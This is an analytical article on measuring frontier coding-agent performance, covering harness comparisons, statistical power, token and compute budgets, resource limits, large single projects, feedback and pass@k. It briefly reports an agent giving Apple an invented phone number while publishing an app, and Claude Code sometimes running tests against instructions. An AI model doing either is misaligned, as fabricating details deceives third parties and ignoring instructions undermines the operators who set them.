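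They also counted flips, which are tasks that one run solves and another doesn't. On the hard tasks, the median share of outcomes that flipped was 13% for a rerun, 13% for a change of harness and 26% for a change of model. Each model also edited mostly the same files whichever harness it ran in. No harness was consistently better on particular tasks. For the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which one harness in a pair solved a task and the other didn't in both rounds, and the same harness solved it both times in only five of them.

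There were two clear exceptions, both involving OpenCode. It trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8 27B on the easier tasks, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the hard ones.

Qwen probably did worse with OpenCode than with Claude Code because of how OpenCode handles long replies. Qwen sometimes reasoned for so long that its reply reached OpenCode's limit of about 32,000 tokens. OpenCode then ended the run, whereas Claude Code asked the model to continue. Of the 34 runs that OpenCode ended this way, 33 failed. When Liu and Han raised OpenCode's limit on the affected tasks, successful runs rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits this explanation but could still be chance (p = 0.076). They did not find a cause for OpenCode's lead with DeepSeek.

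Costs varied more than scores. With GLM-5.3 Flash, a run in Claude Code cost three to four times as much as one in OpenCode but did not solve detectably more tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the full comparison that comes from a leading closed family and has Claude Code as its developer's own harness. Claude Code was two points ahead on the easier tasks and had no lead on the hard ones. The study has no equivalent test for OpenAI's or Google's top models, so its evidence that the developer's harness adds little at the frontier comes from only one of its seven models.

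### How small a difference a test can detect

Liu and Han's calculation of what 45 and 445 tasks can show applies to any comparison of two harnesses. A task that both harnesses solve or both fail doesn't favour either, so only the tasks on which they disagree help to compare them. In Liu and Han's data, two harnesses disagreed on about 14% of tasks, or about 6 out of 45.

If the harnesses are equally good, each of these tasks is equally likely to go either way. When all $k$ of them favour the same harness, the probability of a result at least this lopsided is

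$$p = 2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k}.$$

If two harnesses disagree on five tasks and the same one wins all five, p = 0.063. With six, p = 0.031, so a result below the usual 0.05 threshold requires at least six disagreements. With 45 tasks, there are six or more disagreements only about 62% of the time, so the test would miss a harness's advantage in the other 38% of cases even if that harness won every disagreement. The test would detect a true difference of 13 points about half the time.

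For larger sets, there is a convenient approximation. If $d$ is the share of tasks on which the runs disagree and $n$ the number of tasks, the smallest difference that a test detects 80% of the time is about

$$D \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

The factor 2.8 combines the 5% threshold with the 80% chance of detection. With $d$ = 0.14 and $n$ = 445, $D$ is 5.0 points, and Liu and Han's exact calculation gives 5.2. Detecting the 2.4-point advantage that Z.ai advertises would take about 1,900 tasks at this rate of disagreement, almost four times as many as SWE-bench Verified has. With only 45 tasks, the formula gives an impossible 15.6 points, because two scores can't differ by more than the share of tasks on which the runs disagree, which is 14% here.

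### Why the studies disagree

The large and small effects mostly come from different kinds of comparison, and several causes recur.

**Faulty connections.** A harness needs an adapter, the code that connects it to a benchmark's tasks and grading. Liu and Han cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. OpenCode downloads a search program when it first runs, which fails without internet access, so Liu and Han installed the program in advance. Without it, OpenCode scored 11 points lower with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the hard tasks, a difference of only five tasks. METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. An evaluator who misses such a fault would blame the harness or the model for the low score.

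**Small context windows.** Fan and colleagues compared harnesses that trimmed the history with one that stopped when the context window was full. Trimming added 35.7 points on SWE-bench Verified with a window of 32,000 tokens, 15.9 with 64,000, 5.5 with 96,000 and 2.7 with 128,000. Lewis's trimming experiment showed the same pattern. Trimming can therefore be essential for a model with a small window and make almost no difference for one with a large window.

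**The match between model and harness.** Developers can train a model on transcripts from one harness so that it learns that harness's tools. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained this way lost up to 29 points in a different harness, while versions without this training varied far less. This would explain why Fan and colleagues' smallest model called tools that didn't exist, and may also be why GPT-5.4 nano did much better in Codex than in Terminus 2. It can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well in mini-SWE-agent as in Claude Code.

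When several harnesses are each run once, random variation produces a gap between the best and worst scores even if all the harnesses are equally good. Liu and Han cite ten identical reruns of one configuration on SWE-bench Verified whose scores differed by up to 6 points.

**Weak baselines.** Many of the largest gaps between harnesses have a poor score on one side, such as o4-mini's 6%. These gaps show how much a bad harness can lower a model's score, but they are weak evidence of how much a better harness could raise the score of a model that already runs in a good one.

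The evidence suggests that several widely used harnesses give similar scores on repository repair if they are properly connected and the model has enough room. A poor or mismatched harness can lower scores by tens of points. There is too little evidence to say whether good harnesses also give similar scores on very long tasks or on work other than repairing code.

### Harness gains in money and computing power

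The percentage points a harness adds depend on the starting score, which makes them an awkward measure of its effect. Davidson and colleagues (2023) expressed improvements made after training as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing power used for training to get the same improvement. They estimated a gain of 10 to 100 for some techniques and about 10 for LATS, an agent harness.

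Gundlach, Brown and colleagues attempted an update in 2026 using prices. They took results for 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, converted accuracy to log-odds and plotted it against the cost of the runs. For each harness, this gave the lowest cost at which any model reached a given accuracy. In the strongest cases, switching from a general-purpose harness to a specialised one cut that cost by a factor of about 100.

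By their estimate, the price of a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold a year. If a harness cuts the price by a factor $G$, it is worth

$$\text{years} = \log_{10} G$$

of ordinary progress, so a factor of 100 is worth two years. This is the top of the range, and many changes of harness brought no such gain. On GAIA, the same switch made some models cheaper and more accurate and others worse. Any two models had only a 58% chance of keeping their order when the harness changed.

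Gundlach and colleagues also found that, after accounting for the benchmark and the price of the run, the harness explained more of the variation in accuracy than the model did. This is compatible with the 0.29% in the SWE-Bench Pro V2 analysis because price already reflects much of the difference between strong and weak models, which leaves less for the model to explain. They also compared harnesses of very uneven quality, while Dan and colleagues used three competent ones.

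Every gain is also measured against one general-purpose harness, in which the model takes all its actions by writing Python code. A better baseline would have made the gains smaller. Specialised harnesses may fit their own benchmarks too closely to do as well on other tasks. The factors of 100 in the two studies aren't comparable, because one measures computing power for training and the other the price of using a finished model.

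### Choosing harnesses for a frontier estimate

To find a model's maximum performance, Gundlach and colleagues recommend running it in several harnesses and taking the best result. Since each additional harness multiplies the cost, two are a sensible minimum: the developer's own, such as Claude Code for Claude or Codex for GPT models, and a minimal one such as mini-SWE-agent. The developer's harness is included in case training has tied the model to particular tools. The minimal harness has fewer parts that can go wrong, works with any model and changes little between tests. If the model's developer has no harness, an evaluator can use a general product like OpenCode instead.

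The evaluator should run both harnesses on the same tasks with the same limits, rerun each without changes, and report all four scores. Liu and Han's results for Claude Opus 5.5 lack only a rerun of mini-SWE-agent. The model solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hard tasks in three Claude Code runs, and 37 in one mini-SWE-agent run. The scores differ no more between harnesses than between reruns, and the model's level on these tasks is about 80%.

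If scores differ clearly more between harnesses than between reruns, the evaluator should look for a cause before accepting either score. A quick check is to count the runs in each harness that ended at a limit or left the project unchanged. In OpenCode with Qwen3.8 27B, 32 of the 34 runs that stopped at the reply limit had changed nothing. Fixing such a fault and rerunning the test gives a better estimate of the model than switching harnesses, and it may help with other models too.

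Picking the higher of two harnesses' scores also inflates the result through the luck described in the first section. At Liu and Han's rerun rates, the expected inflation is about 2 points on 45 tasks and half a point on 445. Choosing the harness on a separate development set removes this inflation.

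## Time, tokens and money

Two harnesses need the same limits for a fair comparison, but even equal limits can understate what a model can do. Evaluators have to set some limit, because an agent that doesn't stop on its own can run for days. Any limit also stops some runs that would have succeeded later, and the grading program marks them as failures.

| Limit | What it caps | Successes it tends to cut off |
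|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Everything the model reads and writes during the run | Long runs, because the harness sends the history again at every step |
| Steps | The number of actions | Runs made up of many small actions |
| Time | Minutes or hours on the clock | Runs with slow tests or a slow connection to the model |
| Output length | Tokens in a single reply | Runs in which the model reasons at length before it acts |
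| Money | Tokens multiplied by their prices | Runs of expensive models |

The same limit can affect models very differently. Two dollars buys 50,000 output tokens from Claude Fable 5.2 and 4 million from Claude Haiku 5.5. The Terminal-Bench team gives every task in version 4.0 eight hours, which the top models rarely or never use up. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes reached that limit, and it used 21.6 billion tokens on the whole benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Some of Sonnet 5's replies also exceeded the output limit. The team had not turned on a setting that allows longer replies and thinks that doing so might have helped.

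### Success as a function of the budget

Suppose an agent works on task $i$, and let $T_i$ be the number of tokens it has used when it first submits a correct solution. If it never does, $T_i$ is infinite. The share of tasks solved within a budget of $B$ tokens is then

$$S(B)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}P(T_i\le B).$$

Plotting this against $B$ gives the model's curve of success against budget. One set of runs with a high limit is enough for the whole curve, as long as the log records when each success came. This doesn't work if the harness shows the agent its budget, since an agent with few tokens left may work differently.

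In this invented example, two models try the same 100 tasks.

| Budget per task (tokens) | Fast model | Slow model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 43% | 25% |
| 2 million | 48% | 39% |
| 4 million | 50% | 52% |
| 8 million | 51% | 62% |
| 16 million | 51% | 69% |

The fast model leads by 18 points at 1 million tokens and trails by 18 at 16 million. An evaluator who tested only the smallest budget would pick the wrong model as the strongest and estimate frontier performance at 43% instead of at least 69%.

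An evaluator can check whether a curve has flattened by looking at the gain from the last doubling of the budget. The gain is zero for the fast model and 7 points for the slow one, whose curve is still rising. METR (2026) describes a common version of this check, in which evaluators report the score at a "practical plateau", the point where the curve's slope falls below a chosen value.

The way the failed runs ended gives a second check. A run in which the agent submitted a wrong solution and stopped would have failed with any larger budget too. Only runs that hit the limit could still have succeeded. If $u(B)$ is the share of runs that hit the limit unsolved, then the score with no limit, $S(\infty)$, must satisfy

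$$S(B)\le S(\infty)\le S(B)+u(B).$$

If the slow model had 31 failures at 16 million tokens and 20 of them hit the limit, its score without a limit would be between 69% and 89%. This check doesn't help when agents may keep submitting until the budget runs out, because every failed run then ends at the limit.

A curve can also look flat because something other than the token budget is limiting the runs. If a step cap ends most runs at around 3 million tokens, raising the token budget from 5 million to 50 million has little effect. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that step caps and timeouts can produce such false plateaus.

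According to METR, a single score at a fixed budget is enough if the curve reliably levels off early. METR also mentions setting a tight budget on purpose to keep models from saturating the benchmark. That helps with ranking models, but it lowers an estimate of frontier performance.

### What larger budgets add

McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran six models in one simple harness. Three were from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each attempt had a budget of 10 million tokens on 86 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks and 30 million on 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, 10 to 1,000 times the usual amount for such tests. The harness summarised the history whenever it passed 130,000 tokens, so runs could continue beyond the context window.

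AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on two coding benchmarks by about 25%. AISI doesn't specify whether this means 25 percentage points or 25% of the earlier score. On Terminal-Bench, scores kept rising even at ten times the budget that public evaluations typically report. Newer models usually gained more from large budgets than older ones, so a test with a small budget underestimates the newest models' performance most.

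Some of this gain comes from extra tries. The agents could submit up to 999 solutions per attempt, and in half the runs the harness showed them whether each one was correct. A larger budget therefore allowed more submissions as well as longer work, and the gain could be smaller if agents had only one submission.

The token budget has a large effect in AISI's hacking tests, in which agents search deliberately vulnerable systems for a hidden piece of text. As in coding tasks, the agent works on a command line and can check its own progress. About 8% of the tasks needed at least 10 million tokens. AISI also estimated the models' time horizons at an 80% success rate, instead of METR's 50%. For the strongest models, the time horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million.

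That difference arises because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks and found the fewest tokens with which any agent had solved each one. The number of tokens $T$ grew with the human time $h$ roughly as

$$T\propto h^{a},\qquad a\approx 0.7\text{ to }1.0.$$

A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs five to ten times as many tokens, so giving every task the same budget cuts off the longest ones first. AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a one-minute task uses thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. Token use rises much faster under this rule than under the formula, so the rule is too loose for setting a budget.

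Extra tokens eventually stop helping. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found a plateau for models from every release period it covered. It also estimated that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power needs about 25 times as much computing power when it runs to make up the difference. On a set of medical conversations, AISI's models reached their plateau within the usual budget. These findings are consistent with the gains on coding tasks, since performance can level off at a budget far above the one most evaluators use.

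### Reasoning effort and the cost of a solved task

Many models have a reasoning-effort setting, often from low to max, that controls how much they reason before they act. This setting changes the score enough that Epoch AI's chart for the coding benchmark DeepSWE lists each model once per effort level. All the entries use the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, and make four attempts at each task.

*Should coding-agent benchmarks report task shape, not only aggregate Pass@1*, a forum post by the maintainer of a coding tool, compares two settings, high and max, using public DeepSWE data. The last column is the cost per attempt divided by the share of tasks solved.

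| Effort | Tasks solved | Cost per attempt | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 69.4% | $3.47 | $5.00 |
| Max | 72.7% | $8.39 | $11.54 |

Max effort solves 3.3 more tasks per hundred and costs $492 more per hundred attempts, so each additional solved task costs about $149. That price matters a great deal for an estimate of typical output, because few programmers would pay it for routine work. *SWE-Effi* (2025), a study of coding agents under resource limits, asks whether a 1% improvement is worth a fivefold increase in cost. An estimate of frontier performance should include the max setting if the stated budget allows it, although the 3.3-point gap may be partly due to chance.

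A higher effort setting doesn't always improve a model's score. According to SitePoint, a website for web developers, Claude Opus 5 scored highest on FrontierCode 1.1 at medium effort, with 53.4% on the Main subset, ahead of both low and high effort. An evaluator should therefore try several settings on a development set.

Cost per attempt, $c$, is what one run costs on average, whether or not it succeeds. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$ and the user can recognise a correct solution, the expected cost of retrying until one succeeds is

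$$\text{cost per solved task}=\frac{c}{p}.$$

People usually calculate a benchmark's cost per solved task by dividing total spending by the number of tasks solved, which can greatly understate the cost of hard tasks. If each attempt costs $1, and half the tasks are solved on every attempt and half on one attempt in a hundred, this method gives about $2 per solved task, but retrying until every task is solved would cost $50.50 per task on average.

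Cost per solved task also favours cheap models. On the Kotlin tasks described earlier, it was about 4 cents for GPT-6 Luna and $3.58 for Claude Fable 5.1, although Fable solved far more of the tasks. Luna's low figure doesn't show how much it would cost to solve the tasks that Luna can't.

The cost of a run depends on how the evaluator counts it. Artificial Analysis calculates cost from the price per token, including the discount that developers give for input their servers have recently processed. That discount varies with how a provider routes requests, so the same run can cost different amounts. The calculated cost leaves out infrastructure, engineering and human supervision. Artificial Analysis measures time as the agent's running time, excluding set-up and grading.

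Agents seem to be bad at deciding how much to spend. Ramp Labs, part of a company that sells software for controlling business spending, gave GPT-5.4 a starting budget of 50,000 tokens on SWE-bench Verified tasks. Ramp Labs concluded that the models it tested were poor judges of when their work justified more spending. Ramp has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but evaluators still have good reason to set the budget outside the agent, so that it is the same for every run.

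### Memory and processors

An agent compiles programs, installs packages and runs tests, so it needs memory and processing power as well as tokens. Evaluators run each attempt in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of a machine. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic tested how much that share matters, after noticing that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the public leaderboard and that as many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors.

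The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system treated this amount as a strict maximum and killed a container as soon as it went over, while the leaderboard's system let containers exceed it briefly. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six resource settings, from the strict maximum to no maximum.

| Setting | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate against the strict setting |
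|---|---|---|
| Strict maximum | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommendation | 2.1% | No detectable change |
| No maximum | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Giving agents up to three times the recommended memory reduced crashes but hardly raised the score, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. With more memory than that, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. The agents could now use approaches that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of Python packages, which exhausts the memory under the strict setting before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and need little memory.

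The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points on 227 tasks with 10 runs each. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction with several of its own models but did not test other developers' models rigorously. It also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly at busy times, though it didn't measure this.

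Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each container a set amount of resources and killing it only when it exceeds a higher limit. The two levels should be close enough that any difference in scores between them is within noise. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups match. The Terminal-Bench team adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0, running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing settings that did not affect the results.

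CAIS gave every SWE-Bench Pro task the same 8 processors, 16 GB of memory and 100 minutes, and published those limits. This makes the scores of the models it tested comparable with one another and lets others copy the set-up, but a single set of limits can't show whether more memory or time would have raised the scores.

There is less reason to cap machine resources for a frontier estimate than for a leaderboard. Anthropic wants a cap partly to prevent inflated scores, but if a programmer could rent a larger machine for a few dollars, a solution that needs one is a real success. The evaluator can test with generous resources and include the machine's cost in the budget.

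### Rebuilding whole programs

Most coding benchmarks limit spending to about $1 to $10 per task, according to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*. Epoch AI built the MirrorCode benchmark with METR to allow much more. In each task, an agent must rebuild an existing program from scratch. The agent can run the original and read its documentation, but it cannot access the source code or the internet. It can check its work against visible tests, but on average 34% of the tests are hidden. A task counts as solved only if the new program's output exactly matches the original's on every test.

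One of the 25 programs is gotree, a tool for working with evolutionary trees. It has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and Epoch AI believes the same work would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. At a steady rate of spending, a $10 limit would have ended that run after about half an hour, and the model would have scored zero.

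Even the best versions of gotree failed one of the 2,001 tests, so they don't meet the benchmark's standard. That may explain why reports of the results differ. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that Opus 4.7 led with 56% and that every model still failed on the most complex tasks. The researchers' paper, as Clark (2026) quotes it in *Import AI 466*, counts gotree as successfully rebuilt, along with pkl, a 61,000-line program from Apple. Of the 25 programs, 17 had at least one perfect run and four more had a run above 99%. Those counts take the best of many runs, so they are closer to frontier performance than the 56%, which is one model's average.

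The 19-day run cost $2,600. Epoch AI's leaderboard now allows 10 billion tokens and 7 days per attempt, so it would stop such a run before the halfway point. The paper set no time limit but allowed only 1 billion tokens, except on the large programs. Epoch AI warns that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, partly because these limits differ.

The original programs are public, so models have probably seen their code in training. Models rebuilt several programs for which a screening test found no sign of memorisation, and failed on some for which it did. This suggests that memorisation wasn't the main cause of success, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

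MirrorCode also shows why giving an agent as much time as a person isn't the same as giving it as much money. If an engineer costs $100 an hour and needs two weeks, or 80 working hours, for gotree, the work costs $8,000. Opus 4.7 cost about $18 an hour, so 80 hours would cost about $1,430. For $8,000, Opus 4.7 could work for almost 450 hours or make 32 attempts like the first one.

A time limit is a poor guide to spending unless it also fixes the number of agents. According to NDTV Profit (2026), Anthropic reported that about 1,000 agents took 30 hours to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it in a form that a computer can check. A 30-hour limit would allow that project, although it may have used up to 30,000 hours of agent work.

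Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising costs. Models take on larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, and the model's cost can rise relative to the human cost of the same task. A larger bill therefore doesn't always mean that a model has become more expensive relative to people. As a share of the human cost at the engineer's rate above, the $251 for gotree is between 0.4% and 3%, while a $5 repair that would take an engineer 15 minutes is 20%.

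### Single large projects

Spending thousands of dollars on each task is too expensive for a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, so the evidence about the largest projects comes mostly from single attempts. Kapoor and colleagues call such attempts open-world evaluations if they involve long, realistic work and close reading of the agent's logs. They argue that a large sample is necessary only for estimating average performance, and that a single run can show the best case, which is what an agent can do with enough resources and help past obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested.

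The method deliberately allows human help. If a website requires proof that the visitor is human, or a server crashes, a person can step in, provided that the evaluators record when and why. On a benchmark, these problems would usually count as failures.

In their own experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app, which Apple approved ten days later. People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent couldn't find login details it had received earlier.

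The experiment cost about $1,000. Developing and submitting the app cost only $25, and the rest was spent checking every few minutes whether Apple had finished its review, so the total is a poor guide to the cost of programming. Partway through, without being told to save money, the agent handed the checks to smaller helper agents, which cut the cost from $35 to $3 an hour. The app has a sound switch that does nothing, and the agent gave Apple an invented phone number. Neither counted against the agent, because the test for success was publication.

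In a larger project, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a processor can run. The work took two weeks and about $20,000. The compiler passed 99% of a demanding set of tests for GCC, a standard C compiler, and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. But the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisation turned off, and at around 100,000 lines of code, new fixes began to break things that had worked. Supporters compared the result with what agents could do before, and critics with what a compiler engineer would deliver.

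Two later projects had more practical aims. Cloudflare, an internet services company, rebuilt most of the web framework Next.js in about a week for around $1,100. People and AI worked together on the new version, vinext, which covers 94% of the Next.js programming interface. NDTV Profit reports Anthropic's claim that agents running an earlier version of Fable 5.2 moved an important service from Python to Rust, after which it started up about 26 times faster.

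Such cases give a lower bound on frontier performance for one kind of project, but how often the same agent would succeed again remains unknown. One success in one attempt is compatible, at the usual 5% threshold, with a true success rate as low as 5%. Selective reporting adds to the uncertainty. If 20 teams each try a project that succeeds 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, and successful teams are the most likely to write about their results. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting success rates per dollar or over many attempts where possible, but this usually isn't possible for a $20,000 project.

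It is also hard to tell how much of each result is due to the model alone. The C compiler needed substantial scaffolding around the agents, and people worked alongside the AI on vinext. Most accounts come from the people who ran the project, often at companies that sell the model or a product built with it. Anthropic's claim about its Rust migration, as reported by NDTV Profit, doesn't include the cost, the number of failed attempts or what the engineers did. Critics could examine the C compiler more closely because its code is public, and the first complaint on its issue list is that a minimal test program fails to compile.

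A single project can't rank models either. Suppose one agent would complete a project 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and each tries once. The better agent succeeds while the other fails in only 36% of comparisons. In 48%, both succeed or both fail, and in 16%, only the weaker agent succeeds.

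## Feedback and repeated attempts

An evaluator can spend the same budget on one long attempt or several shorter ones. Within an attempt, the agent can use feedback by running its code, reading the result and revising. The evaluator can also restart the agent from the unchanged project, with no memory of earlier attempts, and keep one of the results. Both methods can raise a score, and evaluations sometimes mix them. When AISI's harness showed agents whether each submission was correct, one attempt became a series of tries with perfectly accurate feedback.

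### Feedback that a developer would have

| Feedback | Would a developer have it? |
|---|---|
| Compiler errors and the output of commands | Yes |
| The project's existing tests | Yes |
| Tests that the agent writes itself | Yes |
| Review comments | Yes, after proposing a change |
| Results of the hidden tests | No |

Hidden-test results reveal part of the answer. In the pylint task described earlier, an agent that saw the error message from a failed run would learn the function name that the tests require and could add a function with that name. Even a pass/fail result without an error message helps, because the agent can keep changing its code until it passes.

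Some teams write failing tests before they ask for a change. Those tests are part of the request, so the agent should have them. The evaluator needs separate tests for grading, since an agent can write code that handles only the cases it has seen.

### What running tests adds

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, counted an average of 8.8 test runs per task in 7,745 public logs of agents working on SWE-bench. They then stopped three agents from running tests. They instructed the agents in the prompt not to run tests or project scripts, and left out the software that the projects need to run. Each agent tried 100 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 100 from SWE-bench Verified.

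| Agent | Tasks | Solved without running tests | Solved with free use of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 63% | 64% |
| | Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Lite | 74% | 73% |
| | Verified | 73% | 75% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Lite | 7% | 6% |
| | Verified | 13% | 14% |

Letting the two commercial agents run tests raised their success rate by 1.25 points on average. In 400 pairs of runs, only the agent that was free to run tests succeeded in 21, and only the agent told not to run them succeeded in 16. This difference could easily be due to chance, but by a rough calculation the counts are also compatible with a true gain of about 4 points. Claude Code sometimes ignored the instruction not to run tests, but it then got a usable test result only about 0.4 times per task, compared with about 5 times when it was free to run them. Running tests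 more than doubled its token use.

The gain was small partly because the repairs were short. Even without running code, the commercial agents found the right files more than 95% of the time, and they finished 54% to 66% of cases with a single edit. The models may also have remembered some fixes from training. Long projects such as rebuilding gotree probably depend much more on running the code, because mistakes build up over many steps.

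The agents' own checks were also poor at catching mistakes. Between 81% and 100% of the commercial agents' failed repairs had passed these checks. An agent that overlooks a case when writing a fix tends to overlook it in the test too.

*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tried to prevent this by having separate agents write the test and the repair. One agent reads the issue and the old code and writes a test without seeing any repair. The harness accepts the test only if it fails on the old code, and the test then stays fixed. The other agent writes a repair, sees the test result and can revise up to five times. In one Django task, the first repair checked an argument's type only if the argument wasn't empty, so an empty list got through. The test caught this, and the repair agent corrected the condition.

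| Repair agent | Who wrote the test | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No separate test | 81.5% | 61.6% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.7% | 62.3% |
| | Benchmark (hidden tests) | 89.7% | 73.4% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | No separate test | 61.2% | – |
| | Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 57.3% | – |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% | – |
| | Benchmark (hidden tests) | 69.4% | – |

Poor tests lowered the score. Tao and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol's tests failed on the old code and passed on the official fix for 87.8% of tasks, compared with 22.2% for Qwen's. A wrong test can lead a model to break a correct repair by changing it.

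Leaked hidden-test results raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 8.2 points on SWE-bench Verified and 11.8 on SWE-bench Pro, so an evaluator who left them visible could overstate the model's ability by about that much. The model's own tests raised the scores by 4.2 and 0.7 points, respectively. Runs with a separate test also had more chances to revise, which may explain part of these smaller gains. To isolate the value of the test, an evaluator would have to give an agent without the test the same extra budget.

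In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), an automated review tool comments on a proposed change and a coding agent revises it. Tests then check whether the revision fixed the problems that human reviewers had raised. The coding agent stays the same throughout, so the score measures the review tool. To measure how much reviews improve an agent's results, an evaluator would also have to let the agent revise without comments, since revising again may fix some faults on its own.

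An estimate of frontier performance should include separate figures for success before and after review, and count the reviewer's time in the cost. The reviewer must not have seen the hidden tests, because their comments can then leak the answer.

### Measuring repeated attempts

Independent attempts need a separate measure, pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over all tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) used it for Codex, an early OpenAI code model that shares its name with today's harness. The test set, HumanEval, has 164 short Python problems.

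An evaluator could estimate pass@5 by making five attempts at each task and counting the tasks with at least one success, but the result would depend heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem and calculated how often a random selection of $k$ would include a success. Suppose $c$ of $n$ attempts succeeded. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to select $k$ attempts, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain only failures, so

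$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With 10 attempts, 3 successes and $k=5$, 21 of the 252 possible selections contain only failures, and the estimate is $1-21/252=0.917$.

Plugging a task's observed success rate into the formula for independent attempts gives estimates of pass@5 that are too low on average. Suppose the task's true success rate is 30%, so its true pass@5 is $1-0.7^5=0.832$. The plug-in method gives this value when exactly three of ten attempts succeed, but the number of successes varies. With one success, for example, Chen and colleagues' formula gives 0.5 and the plug-in method gives 0.41. Averaged over all possible counts, weighted by how likely each is, Chen and colleagues' formula gives the true value of 0.832 and the plug-in method gives 0.760.

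### Why the average score does not determine pass@k

If $p_i$ is the chance that one attempt solves task $i$, then

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

Pass@10 depends on how a model's successes are spread over the tasks, so two models that both average 30% on a single attempt can have very different pass@10 scores. If one model has a 30% chance on every task, its pass@10 is $1-0.7^{10}$, or 97%. If the other always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the rest, its pass@10 is still 30%.

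Real agents are somewhere in between. *SWE-agent* (2024) gives results for six runs of GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives results for ten runs each of several open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified. The fourth column shows what pass@k would be if every task were equally hard for the model.

| Model | Average score | k | Pass@k if tasks were equally hard | Measured pass@k |
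|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17.9% | 6 | 69% | 32.7% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 5 | 88% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 5 | 99% | 76.2% |

Extra attempts helped far less than they would have if all tasks were equally hard, because each model fails some tasks on nearly every attempt.

Bjarnason and colleagues also report pass^k, the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed. For $k=5$, it was 15.5% for DeepSWE-preview and 49.1% for Devstral-2. Pass^k matters for running an agent unsupervised on the same kind of task every day, while pass@k comes closer to measuring what a model can do at all.

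### How success grows with the number of attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, made 250 attempts at each SWE-bench Lite task with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model. One attempt solved 15.9% of the tasks, and at least one of 250 solved 56%. The best published single-attempt system at the time scored 43%. On several kinds of task, they found that the share solved after $k$ attempts roughly follows

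$$\text{pass@}k\approx e^{a k^{b}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are negative numbers fitted to the data. A curve drawn through the two results above has $a=-1.84$ and $b=-0.21$. It predicts 27% for five attempts, and Brown and colleagues measured 29.6%. It also predicts that going from 250 to 500 attempts would add about 5 points for twice the cost.

Some of these successes may be due to unreliable tests. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite tasks gave inconsistent results on the same code, so wrong repairs have many chances to pass over 250 attempts. Their results were similar when they excluded those tasks.

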